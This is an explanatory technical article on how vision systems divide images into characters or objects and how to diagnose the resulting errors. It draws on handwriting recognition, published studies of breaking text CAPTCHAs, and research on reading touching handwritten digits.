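# Diagnosing failures in vision systems when the input cannot be divided as the system assumes

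## How vision systems divide an image, and which inputs break the division

A computer vision system takes in an image and produces a description of it, such as the text on a scanned page or a list of the cars in a street. Almost every such description has parts, such as letters, lines of text or objects, but the image is a grid of coloured dots with nothing to mark where one part stops and the next starts. The system therefore has to divide the image, and its designers have to decide beforehand what form the division takes, for example one patch of ink per character, one rectangular box per car, or columns in order from left to right. A system's *decomposition assumption* is what its design assumes about how an image divides into parts. When an image does not fit the assumption, the output goes wrong, and whoever repairs the system has to find out which component produced the error.

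When the foot of the 1 in a handwritten "10" runs into the side of the 0, a program that looks for connected patches of ink finds one patch. If it passes that patch to a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed set (here the ten digits), the answer will be a single digit, perhaps a 6. That answer will be wrong however well the classifier tells digits apart. The program could cut the patch in two before classifying it, but it would need to know where to cut, and a person decides that after recognizing the two digits. The other option is to train a model that maps the whole picture to "10" without cutting it.

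Joined-up handwriting causes this problem in nearly every word. Kenneth Sayre described it as a paradox in 1973: a machine cannot recognise a cursive word without segmenting it into letters, and cannot segment it without recognising it. Vinciarelli (2003), in *Offline Cursive Handwriting*, called the paradox an important limit on any approach that relies on segmentation, and noted that few researchers were still trying to cut words into letters by then. A system can try many cuts and keep the one that gives the best reading, so this isn't a paradox in the logical sense. It affects only systems that have to finish cutting before they start to read.

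### Cutting first

A *segment-then-classify pipeline* cuts an image into parts in one stage and labels each part in a separate stage. *A Survey of methods and strategies in character segmentation* (1996) already called this the "classical" approach. Older versions of Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for optical character recognition (OCR, the conversion of images of text into machine-readable text), worked this way. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) note that the classifier's performance drops severely when the first stage supplies bad single-character images, so the whole system's performance largely depends on how well that stage cuts the image.

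In symbols, let $x$ be the image and $\hat z$ the one segmentation that the cutting stage chooses. It yields pieces $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the pipeline treats the probability of a reading $y = y_1 \dots y_n$ as

$$P(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The formula assumes that $\hat z$ is correct, that there are exactly as many characters as pieces, and that each piece contains everything the classifier needs to label it. If $\hat z$ is wrong, no later factor in the product can correct the error.

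A system can instead leave the segmentation open and add up the evidence over all of them:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(y, z \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z).$$

Suppose the cutting stage gives the touching "10" a probability of 0.55 of being one piece and 0.45 of being two. Given one piece, the classifier assigns "6" a probability of 0.5; given two, it assigns "10" a probability of 0.9. The pipeline keeps only the one-piece division and outputs "6". Summing over both divisions gives "6" a score of 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 and "10" a score of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, so "10" wins even though the cutting stage rated two pieces less likely.

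The number of terms is a concern. An image of $n$ narrow slices has $n-1$ borders, each of which may or may not hold a cut, so there are $2^{n-1}$ possible segmentations, or 524,288 for 20 slices. In *Segmental Recurrent Neural Networks*, Kong, Dyer and Smith (2015) use dynamic programming to avoid scoring each one separately. For each position in the input, their algorithm stores the total score of all the ways to cut and label everything before that position, and it builds each new total from the stored ones. The work then grows with the square of $n$, or more slowly if one caps the length of a segment.

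Researchers also searched the possible cuts directly, without summing over them. In the early 1990s, Flann's *Recognition-based Segmentation of On-line Cursive Handwriting* described a system that recorded pen movements from a tablet, broke each word into strokes, and gave every run of one to six neighbouring strokes to a neural network for letters of that size. Most such runs are not letters, so Flann also trained the networks on random fragments labelled "other". A search then looked for a chain of runs, without gaps or overlaps, that spelled a word in a dictionary of 10,748 English words. The error rate averaged 6.2 per cent for writers whose handwriting the system had trained on and 10.8 per cent for new ones. The system relied heavily on the dictionary to rule out wrong readings, such as "cvre" for "are", that came from reasonable ways to cut the ink. As a result, it could not recognise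 a word outside the dictionary.

### Reading without a cut

An *end-to-end recogniser* is a single trained model that maps the image to the final output with no separate cutting stage. For text, the training method that long dominated the field, as Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza (2025), in *Handwritten Text Recognition*, recount, is Connectionist Temporal Classification (CTC). The network passes over an image of a line in narrow steps, and at each step it outputs a probability for every character and for a "blank". An alignment assigns one symbol to each step. To turn an alignment into text, one merges repeated symbols and then drops the blanks, so that c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". The probability of a text $t$ is the sum over every alignment $a$ that collapses to it, with $M$ the number of steps:

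$$P(t \mid x) = \sum_{a \to t} \; \prod_{i=1}^{M} P(a_i \mid x).$$

The training data doesn't have to mark where each letter ends. *Enhancing Handwritten Text Recognition with N-gram sequence decomposition and Multitask Learning* (2020) presents this as the way out of Sayre's paradox, with possible alignments replacing an exact segmentation.

Explicit segments can still be useful. Kong and colleagues compared their own model, which scores whole segments, with a CTC model on handwritten words from 150 writers, testing both on writers who were not in the training set. The CTC model had an error rate of 13.8 per cent. Their model had an error rate of 5.4 per cent when the training data included the letter boundaries, and 2.7 per cent when it did not and the model had to sum over the possible boundaries. The networks were tiny, and the input was pen strokes rather than pictures. The two versions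 of their model were almost level on the development data (4.3 and 4.2 per cent), so the advantage of training without the boundaries may be partly luck, but the gap between their model and CTC is harder to attribute to chance.

"End-to-end" is also a matter of degree. The newer Tesseract that Song and Shmatikov studied reads each line without cutting it into letters, but an earlier stage has already cut the page into lines. Archives and historians often prefer systems with a separate line-detection stage. One reason, according to Kiessling (2026) in *End-to-End Text Line Detection and Ordering*, is that a person can inspect, correct or discard the detected lines, whereas the output of a model that goes straight from page to text is harder to audit. This makes the detected lines very useful for tracing errors.

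### What an end-to-end recogniser still assumes

Removing the cutting stage also removes the assumption about cuts, but several other assumptions remain. They are easier to overlook because they are not explicit in the code.

Garrido-Munoz and colleagues sort handwriting tasks by reading order. A single line has one direction, a paragraph has two (along the line, then down to the next), and a document with several blocks of text has a third, which may follow rules specific to each manuscript. CTC alignments run in one direction, and *Meta-DAN* (2025) accordingly describes CTC-based recognisers as limited to images with a single column of text. Models that generate their output one character at a time, moving their attention around the page, can handle more complicated layouts, but they follow the reading order they learned from the training pages.

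A system can also fix the number of parts in advance. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) describes a network that reads a whole house number at once, with one output for the length and one for each of five digit positions. It multiplies the digit probabilities much as a pipeline does, but each probability depends on the whole image instead of a cut-out piece. The length output has seven possible values, 0 to 5 and "more than 5". The network therefore flags a longer number, which is better than a silent error, but cannot read it.

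The last of these assumptions is that the text resembles the training text. Bayes' theorem shows where it enters. The most probable text is the one that maximises

$$P(x \mid y)\,P(y),$$

where $P(x \mid y)$ measures how well the text $y$ accounts for the image, and $P(y)$ is the probability of that text before anyone looks at the image. $P(y)$ is the *language prior*. Older systems kept it in a separate language model, which an engineer could switch off. In an end-to-end recogniser it usually sits inside the same network as everything else.

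The language prior helps when the ink is faint and the word is ordinary, but it causes errors when the word is unusual. *LinguDistill* (2026), a study of vision-language models (models that take images and text as input and generate text), reports that one model read the string "PEAEC" as "peace". That model failed on 11 of 50 nonsense strings, against 4 for a comparison model with a weaker language prior. The counts are small, but they agree with *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026), which found that a leading text-recognition model's mistakes on rare letter combinations were mostly corrections towards familiar words and seldom looked like visual noise. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) found that end-to-end models lost 40 to 60 per cent of their precision on random text, while pipelines largely kept theirs. Much milder mismatches than random letters can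 also reduce accuracy. *N-gram Injection into Transformers for Dynamic Language Model Adaptation* (2026) found that accuracy fell on test collections whose language differed from the training text only in its statistics.

### Inputs that break an assumption

An image can fail to divide as a system expects in quite different ways.

- Parts touch, as in the "10" above, where one patch of ink holds two characters.
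- Parts overlap. *CALText* (2021), on handwritten Urdu, describes letters that lie exactly on top of other letters, so that no cut between them exists.
- Parts are broken. In the same script the gaps inside a word are sometimes wider than the gaps between words, and a system that cuts at wide gaps will break the word up.
- Objects are composite. A transporter with six cars on its deck is one vehicle in traffic and seven in a stocktake, and the rule "one box per object" does not settle which count is right.
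- Things have no boundary. Two careful people asked to draw a box around drifting smoke will draw two different boxes.
- There are more parts than the system allows for, such as a six-digit house number in front of the five-digit reader.
- Parts come in an unexpected order. Kiessling's example is a note in the margin with a mark in the main text to show where it belongs.

People can easily separate touching digits, so a machine that fails to do so is wrong. The right answer for Kiessling's marginal note is less clear. One convention for transcribing manuscripts inserts the note at the mark, another prints it separately at the end of the page, and the page is consistent with both. *Ground truth*, the correct answer against which a system is scored, usually comes from human annotators, and here it depends on which convention they followed. The same is true of the transporter and the smoke.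 A bad score on such inputs may reflect a disagreement about conventions, and it's worth ruling that out before looking for a faulty component.

### Naming and counting the errors

A system makes a *merge error* when it treats two or more real parts as one, as when it reads the r and n in "modern" as an m ("modem"). It makes a *split error* when it treats one real part as two or more, as when it reads "modem" as "modern". Other errors in reading "modern" are an *omission*, which leaves out a part ("moden"), an *insertion*, which adds a part that is not there ("moderns"), and a *substitution*, which gives a part the wrong label ("modarn"). The same terms apply to objects, so an object detector that draws one box around two pedestrians has made a merge error. In a *binding error*, which mostly concerns scenes, the system assigns a feature in the image to the wrong object. For example, it reports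 a blue cube when shown a red cube and a blue ball.

For text, the usual score is the *character error rate* (CER):

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substitutions, deletions (omitted characters) and insertions in the shortest list of edits that turns the ground truth into the output, and $N$ is the number of characters in the ground truth. Reading "modern" as "modem" takes one substitution (m for r) and one deletion (the n), so the CER is 2/6, or 33 per cent. Reading "modem" as "modern" takes one substitution and one insertion, so the CER is 2/5, or 40 per cent. *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR* (2026) notes that CER can exceed 100 per cent only when there are insertions. For example, reading "I" as "the" takes one substitution and two insertions, so the CER is 3/1, or 300 per cent.

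The formula has no term for merges or splits, so "modem" and "nodarn" both score 33 per cent, even though "nodarn" contains two unrelated misreadings and no division error. The score also doesn't show which errors came from the language prior. *WildHandBench* (2026), a test set of difficult handwriting, adds a second measure to estimate what share of the errors came from the prior rather than from poor perception. It aligns the output with the ground truth and has a separate language model score each mismatch. Its rule that all inserted text with no counterpart in the ground truth comes from the prior seems too strong, because a split error can add a letter for purely visual reasons.

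### Finding the part at fault

*Stage substitution* replaces the output of one stage with the ground truth and leaves the other stages unchanged. The improvement in the final result measures how much error that stage contributed.

*Joint Line Segmentation and Transcription for End-to-End Handwritten Paragraph Recognition* (2016) reports that a line reader had a character error rate of 8.4 per cent on a standard collection of English handwriting when it received correctly cut lines. With lines from three automatic cutting methods, the rate was 9.3, 10.2 and 15.5 per cent. So bad cuts caused nearly half of the error with the worst method and about a tenth of it with the best. The same work tested a network that read whole paragraphs with no explicit line cutting, and its error rate was 6.8 per cent, lower than the line reader's on correctly cut lines. The two readers were different kinds of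 network, so this comparison does not establish that cutting into lines does harm even when the cuts are right.

Stage substitution works only if the investigator can replace a stage's output, and an end-to-end recogniser may have no such stage. *Controlled perturbation* uses only the system's input and output. The investigator changes one property of the input, holds the rest fixed, and observes the output. If errors rise as that property changes, the system depends on it.

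*Reading or Guessing?* (2026) applies this to vision-language models that transcribe editions of Ancient Greek texts. One test swaps neighbouring letters in 5, 10 or 25 per cent of the words and scores the output against the altered text. A model that reads the page will copy the altered words and keep a low character error rate (CER), while one that relies on its language prior will correct them and get a higher CER. Another test swaps whole words without changing their spelling, which separates a prior about spelling from a prior about which words follow each other.

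## Segmentation and recognition measured separately on distorted-text CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from programs. For many years, the usual kind showed visitors a row of distorted characters to type. Companies made these tests as hard for machines as they could, so the tests can also serve as an experiment on which parts of reading are hard for machines. Chellapilla and Simard (2004) used them this way in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* ("human interaction proof" is another name for a CAPTCHA). They wrote that programs had read clean printed text well for ten years but still read joined-up handwriting, the material of Sayre's paradox, too poorly for most people to rely on. They wanted to know what accounted for the difference.

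The researchers took six schemes from five websites and built a segment-then-classify pipeline for each. A short program written for each scheme located the characters. A convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, then labelled them one by one. The network had the same design for every scheme but different training images. Each scheme had 2,500 hand-labelled images, of which 500 were used to test segmentation and 200 to test recognition.

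Chellapilla and Simard did not use a dictionary. Yahoo's first scheme used only about 600 English words, so a program could pass about once in 600 tries by picking one at random. Chellapilla and Simard wanted programs to pass a good test at most once in 10,000 tries. Omitting the dictionary also kept a language prior from hiding vision errors.

### How the two stages multiply

Let $s$ be the share of images in which the first stage locates all the characters correctly, $r$ the share of correctly located characters that the network labels correctly, and $n$ the number of characters. If the network's errors on different characters are independent, the pipeline reads the whole string correctly with probability

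$$P(\text{string correct}) = s\,r^{n}.$$

For Mailblocks, an email service, the formula gives 0.888 × 0.959⁷, or 66.2 per cent. Setting $s = 1$ gives $r^n$, the success rate with perfect segmentation, and setting $r = 1$ gives $s$, the success rate with perfect recognition. This calculates the effect of stage substitution, since nobody reran the pipeline with corrected cuts. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for the rates that Chellapilla and Simard reported. All figures except the lengths are percentages.

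| Scheme | Characters ($n$) | Segmentation ($s$) | Recognition ($r$) | Whole string | With perfect segmentation | With perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 7 | 88.8 | 95.9 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 88.8 |
| Register | 5 | 95.4 | 87.1 | 47.8 | 50.1 | 95.4 |
| Yahoo | 4.8 (average) | 56.2 | 90.3 | 34.4 | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| Ticketmaster | 6.23 (average) | 16.6 | 82.3 | 4.9 | 29.7 | 16.6 |
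| Yahoo version 2 | 5 | 58.4 | 95.2 | 45.7 | 78.2 | 58.4 |
| Google | 6.5 (average) | 10.2 | 89.3 | 4.9 | 47.9 | 10.2 |

The contrast is largest for Google's scheme, where perfect segmentation would raise the success rate from 4.9 per cent to about 48 per cent, while perfect recognition would raise it only to 10.2 per cent. Characters in Google's CAPTCHAs often touched, and the solver's first stage separated only connected patches of ink, so it left touching characters joined.

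Chellapilla and Simard concluded that most of the errors came from segmentation. This is wrong for Mailblocks, the scheme about which they first said it. It looks right only if one compares the 88.8 per cent of whole images segmented correctly with the 95.9 per cent of single characters recognised correctly. Over seven characters, a 4.1 per cent error rate spoils about a quarter of the strings, whereas bad segmentation spoils 11.2 per cent. Recognition therefore causes the larger loss for Mailblocks, and for Register by a wide margin. Their conclusion fits the other four schemes at the level of whole strings, though for Yahoo's first scheme the difference (61.3 against 56.2) is small enough to be chance with test sets of this size.

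The $r^n$ estimate assumes that character errors are independent. If a badly warped image tends to spoil several characters at once, the errors are concentrated in fewer strings, and more strings are fully correct than $r^n$ predicts. Even then, recognition remains the larger loss for Register, because the share of fully correct strings can't exceed the share of correct characters, which is 87.1 per cent, and the segmentation rate is higher than that. For Mailblocks the limit is 95.9 per cent, so strongly clustered errors could make segmentation the larger loss.

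The 48 per cent for Google may also be too high, because the recognition rate is for correctly located characters, and images that are hard to segment may also be hard to read after they are segmented. When the stages interact in this way, it is harder to tell which one caused a failure.

A low segmentation rate also reflects the segmentation program used, so the table doesn't measure the difficulty of each scheme alone. Chellapilla and Simard called their method for Google "very simple" and expected a better one to do much better. Other researchers had already solved 92 per cent of the images in Yahoo's first scheme. How Chellapilla and Simard spent their time is probably better evidence for their view. They spent most of their development time on segmentation, with new code for every scheme, and still got rates from 10 to 95 per cent. One network design, retrained for each scheme, recognised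 82 to 96 per cent of characters across all six.

### People and a network on single characters

If recognition is the easy part for a machine, a machine should compare well with people once both know where the characters are. *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) made a first comparison, but the network received single characters, while people had to segment and read strings of eight. The same team removed this difference in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005). Forty-four employees of a large software company saw characters one to a box, and the network received characters with the same kinds of distortion. The researchers used 31 letters and digits, leaving out I, O, Q, 0 and 1 as too easy to confuse.

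In seven experiments, each with one kind of distortion at increasing strength, the network did as well as the people or better.

- With small ripples along the strokes, people were very accurate up to level 40 on the study's scale and poor from level 60. The network stayed above 99.5 per cent up to level 60 and above 96 per cent at level 80.
- When the distortion bent and stretched the whole character, both stayed above 85 per cent, with the network slightly ahead.
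- With thin curves drawn across the characters, human accuracy fell quickly once the density of curves passed 1.5. The network stayed above 95 per cent up to the highest density, 2.5.
- Thick curves across the characters were hardest for both. The network's error rate, as the first 2005 study gives it, rose from 0.27 per cent at the lowest density to 34 per cent at the highest, where the curves hid much of the character. People did worse still.
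- Thick curves that did not cross the character made almost no difference to either. The network's error rate never went above 0.36 per cent.
- Curves in the background colour, which break a character into pieces, also did little harm to the network. Its error rate at the highest density was 0.06 per cent for thin curves and 1.16 per cent for thick ones.

The comparison slightly favored the network, which trained on 90,000 characters for each setting, while the people had no comparable practice. The study's title is therefore a bit strong as a claim about reading in general. The difference in training matters less for deciding whether segmentation or recognition is the harder step, because the network made few errors on isolated characters at any level of distortion that people could cope with. Distorting the characters further would therefore have done little to help a CAPTCHA designer stop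 machines without also stopping people.

### Why finding characters is harder than naming them

A classifier for isolated characters only has to choose among a few dozen labels, and its designers can train it on thousands of examples of each. A program that looks for characters also has to reject everything that isn't one, such as half of an M, a gap that includes bits of the letters on either side, or a stray curve that resembles a C. Chellapilla and Simard pointed out that the space of such non-characters is too vast to sample. A network trained only on real characters hasn't learned to reject non-characters, and often labels them with high confidence. The program also has to try many positions, which takes computing time.

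Suppose that the program has found 20 candidates in an image, and 8 of them are the true characters. The number of ways to choose 8 is

$$\binom{20}{8} = 125{,}970.$$

Picking the eight true characters at random from 20 candidates would succeed once in 125,970 tries. When Chellapilla and Simard ran a trained network over whole images, it produced several candidates for each true character. The number of possible selections grows quickly with the number of false candidates, from 12,870 with one per true character to 10,518,300 with three. These figures overstate the practical difficulty, because the characters must run from left to right without much overlap and the network scores some candidates higher than others.

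This suggested a different kind of test. In a string, the shapes are not already identified as characters for the program, so thick curves that did little harm beside a single character become false candidates. Microsoft used a design of this sort on Hotmail's sign-up page. In the first 2005 study, people read more than 91 per cent of the characters correctly in one such design and more than 89 per cent in a harder one. The researchers took this as a sign that people segment far better than machines, but the product rule applies to people too. At 91 per cent per character, a person would get an entire eight-character string right 47 per cent of the time, and at 89 per cent, 39 per cent of the time. The true figures are probably higher, since human mistakes are likely to cluster in certain strings and certain people. Even so, the researchers wanted people to pass about 90 per cent of the time,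 and these rates don't show that they would.

### Cutting and reading in one step

Designers followed the advice, and by 2014 almost all of the prominent schemes made neighbouring characters overlap. A program that had to finish segmenting the text before it began recognising characters needed new hand-written rules for each scheme.

Chellapilla and Simard had sketched an alternative in which the recogniser scores many candidates and the program keeps the most probable combination, but they had no results for it. Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues built such a system in *The End is Nigh* (2014). It proposed many cuts, scored the resulting pieces as characters, and chose among complete readings by a weighted vote, much as Flann's handwriting system had searched through runs of pen strokes. They trained it on each scheme but changed none of its settings. On eight schemes, it solved between 5.3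 per cent (Yahoo) and 55.2 per cent (Baidu, a Chinese search engine) of the strings. The usual threshold for calling a scheme insecure was 1 per cent.

The new system's main advantage was its generality. It solved 51 per cent of strings on the news site CNN's scheme, where the best earlier method had solved 16 per cent. On the 2011 version of reCAPTCHA, Google's service for other websites, it solved 22.7 per cent, while a method with hand-built segmentation had reached 40.4 per cent. Judging the whole string at once also helped, since a faster version that decided the characters two at a time was 3.4 percentage points less accurate on average.

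Joint processing made errors harder to diagnose. When the system misread a piece between two correctly read neighbours, the cause could be a bad cut or a bad reading of a good cut, and the system could not determine which. During training, a person reviewed these cases, discarding the badly cut pieces and adding the correctly cut but misread ones to the training set. A single $r$ would also have described the system poorly, because its accuracy fell towards the middle of the string.

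Bursztein and colleagues made 16,000 six-letter CAPTCHAs in one plain font and varied only the spacing, from no gap to an overlap of seven pixels. People and the program both did worse as the letters closed up. Any overlap that brought the program's success rate close to zero also brought people's below 20 per cent. This is fairly strong evidence that crowding alone could no longer distinguish people from machines, although the people were paid online workers and the researchers discarded unusually fast or slow answers.

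*A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (2017), published in *Science* by Dileep George and colleagues at Vicarious, combined segmentation and recognition more thoroughly. A generative model describes how an image could have been produced, here from character shapes that may partly hide one another. The model reads an image by finding the arrangement of shapes that best accounts for it, so it segments and recognises in the same calculation. It broke text CAPTCHAs without rules written for particular schemes, and it beat deep neural networks on a test of text in photographs while using 300 times less training data.

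That efficiency depended on other assumptions. In Ideastream's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017), George explained that the brain makes assumptions about the visual world that deep networks do not, and that his team had built some of them into the model. So the model worked without a fixed segmentation, but its designers had decided in advance how shapes are put together and how one can cover another.

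### Text CAPTCHAs today

Distorted text is now a weak barrier. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, calls traditional CAPTCHAs obsolete against current vision-language models, and *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a market dominated by checks on behaviour, such as mouse movements. Researchers still design text tests, especially for scripts that machines read less well. Shibbir, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA*, report that OCR software recognised on average no more than 20 per cent of the characters in any of their six variants. Their design relies on the weakness of existing Bengali OCR, which may not protect it for long, since the schemes of 2004 also defeated off-the-shelf OCR before a network trained on their own characters broke them.

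The remaining errors look different from those of 2004. *CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) tested 11 vision-language models, all since superseded, on text CAPTCHAs. The models averaged 84 per cent on printed words and 57 per cent on mixed letters and digits, compared with 99.8 and 87 per cent for people. The paper attributes the lower score to confusion between look-alikes, such as 0 and O or 5 and S, and between capital and small letters. These substitutions are recognition errors, and people make them too.

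Chong tested current models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 500 strings in which each letter was drawn as a pattern of typed symbols, so the reader had to group many symbols into one letter. No model solved any of them. However, the strings were 7 to 15 characters long, and by the product rule, a model with a 50 per cent chance of reading each character correctly would solve an 11-character string only about once in 2,000 tries. The best model's answers were on average 55 per cent similar to the true strings, so it was reading part of the text.

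## Touching handwritten digits, cut apart or read whole

By the mid-1990s, banks and government agencies had machines that read handwritten numbers on cheques and forms. The digits still touched, even though the people writing them, unlike CAPTCHA designers, weren't trying to defeat a program. Numbers are also harder to check than words. Flann's handwriting system could reject "cvre" because it wasn't in the dictionary, but 47 and 417 are both valid amounts. A program that reads numbers therefore has to work out where one digit ends and the next begins mostly from the ink.

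### Finding pieces of ink

*Component-Based Handprint Segmentation Using Adaptive Writing Style Model* (Garris, 1996) describes two versions of a form reader built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both start from *connected components*, the separate patches of ink. Pixels that touch only at a corner count as connected. The older version treated almost every component as one digit, though it discarded components with too few or too many pixels and joined the detached top stroke of a 5 to its body. Broken digits therefore tended to cause insertions, and touching digits caused deletions, usually with substitutions as well.

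The newer version first checks whether a component is too large to be one digit. It estimates the writer's stroke width and character height, then measures how wide the component is and how many full-height strokes its ink would make. In Garris's example, a component is 1.4 times as wide as the writing is tall and has enough ink for 4 strokes. The limit for a single character of that width is about 1.8 strokes, so the program cuts the component. It tries vertical cuts, keeps those that leave two pieces small enough to be single digits, and picks the best by the same measurements. Then it bends the chosen cut to follow the outline of the ink, so that the cut crosses as few strokes as possible.

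Garris ran both versions on 490 forms with the same classifier, so only the segmentation differed. Deletions fell from 2,038 to 361, and the share of number fields read entirely correctly rose from 79.2 to 86.1 per cent. About three quarters of the remaining errors were substitutions, and Garris concluded that the classifier was now responsible for much of the remaining error. That is plausible, but a bad cut can also cause a substitution. When the top stroke of one digit touched a 1 on its right, the new program tended to cut through the middle of the stroke and leave the 1 looking like a 7. This happened only about 15 times, up from 9, but nobody counted how many of the other substitutions started with a bad cut.

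### A graph of candidate pieces

Garris's program fixes one set of cuts before it recognises anything. The main alternative is *over-segmentation*, in which the program makes more cuts than it needs, as Flann's does, and chooses among them later. It works in four steps.

1. A cutting routine proposes places to cut, for example where the upper and lower outlines of the ink come close together.
2. The program builds a graph with a node for each proposed cut and one for each end of the string. An arc between two nodes stands for all the ink between them.
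3. A classifier labels the ink on each arc and gives the label a penalty, which is low if the ink looks like that digit.
4. A search finds the path from the left end to the right end with the lowest total penalty. The labels along that path are the reading.

Suppose someone writes 21 with the digits touching. The program proposes one cut through the middle of the 2 and another between the digits, which gives three pieces of ink, A, B and C. The penalties below are invented, and the table lists only the best label for each arc.

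| Ink on the arc | Best label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A (left half of the 2) | 7 | 1.9 |
| B (right half of the 2) | 1 | 1.2 |
| C (the 1) | 1 | 0.4 |
| A + B (the whole 2) | 2 | 0.7 |
| B + C | 6 | 1.5 |
| A + B + C (everything) | 4 | 0.9 |

The search works from left to right and stores the lowest total penalty for reaching each node. The penalty for reaching the first cut is 1.9. The penalty for reaching the second is 0.7 if A and B form one digit and 1.9 + 1.2 = 3.1 if they are separate, so the program stores 0.7. The three routes to the right end have penalties of 0.9 for everything as one digit, 1.9 + 1.5 = 3.4 by way of the first cut, and 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 by way of the second. The lowest is 0.9, so the program outputs "4".

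This is a merge error, even though the correct cut was among the candidates and the classifier labelled the ink on both sides of it correctly. If each penalty is the negative logarithm of the classifier's score, the scores were 0.50 for the 2, 0.67 for the 1 and 0.41 for the 4. The classifier was more confident of either true digit than of the false one. The search rejected "21" because that reading includes two penalties, and this kind of search favours merging unless merged digits get very bad scores. Adding up the evidence over all segmentations corrected the touching "10" in the earlier example, but it doesn't help here because only one path in the table spells "21".

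Split errors happen when a classifier gives high scores to fragments of a digit. In an example from *Segmentation-Free Approaches for Handwritten Numeral String Recognition* (Hochuli, Oliveira and colleagues, 2018), a program cut a 9 in two, and a classifier read the halves as 0 and 1 with high confidence.

### Training the whole graph

Like the networks in the CAPTCHA solvers, a classifier trained only on single digits hasn't learned to reject anything else. In 1998 a team at AT&T published a way to train the classifier inside the graph, in what they called a graph transformer network. For each training image, a person supplies the correct string but doesn't mark the cuts. The program searches the graph twice, once over all paths and once over only the paths that spell the correct string. If $C_{\text{best}}$ and $C_{\text{correct}}$ are the two lowest totals, the loss is

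$$L = C_{\text{correct}} - C_{\text{best}}.$$

The loss is zero when the best path is a correct one. In the example it is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. Training lowers the penalties for reading A + B as 2 and C as 1, and raises the penalty for reading everything as 4. If each of these three penalties changes by 0.2, the total for "21" falls to 0.7 and the total for "4" rises to 1.1, so the program reads the image correctly. Nobody has to collect examples of wrong cuts, because the search finds the ones that cause errors.

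This loss falls to zero as soon as the correct reading draws level with its rivals, so it builds no safety margin. The team therefore preferred a loss that takes every path into account:

$$L = -\ln \frac{\sum_{\text{correct paths}} e^{-C}}{\sum_{\text{all paths}} e^{-C}}.$$

The fraction is the correct string's share of the total weight. With the labels in the table, it is 41 per cent before the change and 55 per cent after it, so training would keep widening the gap between the two readings.

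The team tested joint training on lower-case words written on a tablet. The character error rate of the over-segmentation system fell from 8.5 to 6.3 per cent without a dictionary, and from 2.0 to 1.4 per cent with a dictionary of 25,461 words. Joint training removed between a quarter and a third of the errors and the dictionary removed more than three quarters, but a program that reads numbers can use only joint training.

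Joint training also left the cutting routine unchanged, because the team found it practical to adjust only the stages after it. If the routine fails to propose the right cut, rescoring cannot produce the right path. Joint training contributed little to the AT&T cheque reader, which went into US banks in 1996 and read millions of cheques a day. The reader got 82 per cent of machine-printed business cheques right and 1 per cent wrong, and passed the rest to a person, while its predecessor got 68 per cent right. The team attributed the improvement mainly to a bigger classifier with more training data, better use of the rules for writing amounts, and a design that was easier to tune.

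Researchers were already trying to read touching digits without cutting them apart. Hochuli and colleagues describe a 1992 network that scanned across whole ZIP codes and read 66 per cent of 3,000 images correctly. Six years later, such networks still did no better than over-segmentation.

### Touching pairs and the counting problem

Most digits on a form don't touch, so a test on ordinary forms says little about contact. The Touching Pairs dataset, published in 2013 and distributed by UFPR, the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, isolates it. Each of its 79,464 images is a single connected component containing two digits. The researchers reported results for four types of contact:

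- Type I: the digits touch at one point.
- Type II: they touch along one stretch of stroke.
- Type III: there is no obvious place to cut.
- Type V: they touch in several places.

Hochuli and colleagues (2018) used this dataset to compare published cutting methods with three systems that make no cuts. The simplest is an end-to-end recogniser with 1,110 possible answers: the ten digits, the hundred pairs from 00 to 99, and the thousand triples from 000 to 999. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each system read correctly.

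| System | All | I | II | III | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method with one cut | 88.03 | 90.40 | 90.78 | 89.01 | 64.88 |
| Best method with many cuts (45 on average) | 93.80 | 97.87 | 94.23 | 97.55 | 76.76 |
| One classifier, 1,110 answers | 94.37 | 94.33 | 95.13 | 96.13 | 91.90 |
| The same, with a length estimator | 96.05 | 95.95 | 96.87 | 98.03 | 93.35 |
| Length estimator and three classifiers | 97.12 | 97.02 | 97.89 | 98.97 | 93.03 |

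The single classifier beats the best cutting method by only half a percentage point overall. Almost all of its advantage comes from pairs that touch in several places, and it does worse on types I and III. However, the scoring favoured methods that make many cuts, because it counted a pair as correct if the right two digits appeared anywhere among the pieces. In practice, a system would still have to choose those digits over the wrong ones, as in the example of "21" and "4". The cutting method's 93.80 per cent is therefore an upper limit, and the real advantage of reading pairs whole is probably larger.

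Most of the single classifier's errors were pairs that it took for one digit or for three. It read a 60 as 610, for instance. The system had no cutting stage, but it still had to work out how many digits there were. This uncertainty also lowered accuracy on isolated digits. A classifier that chose among only the ten digits read 99.6 per cent of them correctly, while the one with 1,110 possible answers read 97.68 per cent correctly.

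The researchers therefore trained a second network to estimate the number of digits, from one to four. If its confidence in one length is at least 95 per cent, the system considers only answers of that length. Otherwise, the system picks the most probable answer from the two most likely lengths. This raised accuracy on touching pairs to 96.05 per cent. An earlier system by the same team, which used the length estimate to choose among separate classifiers for one, two and three digits, reached 97.12 per cent.

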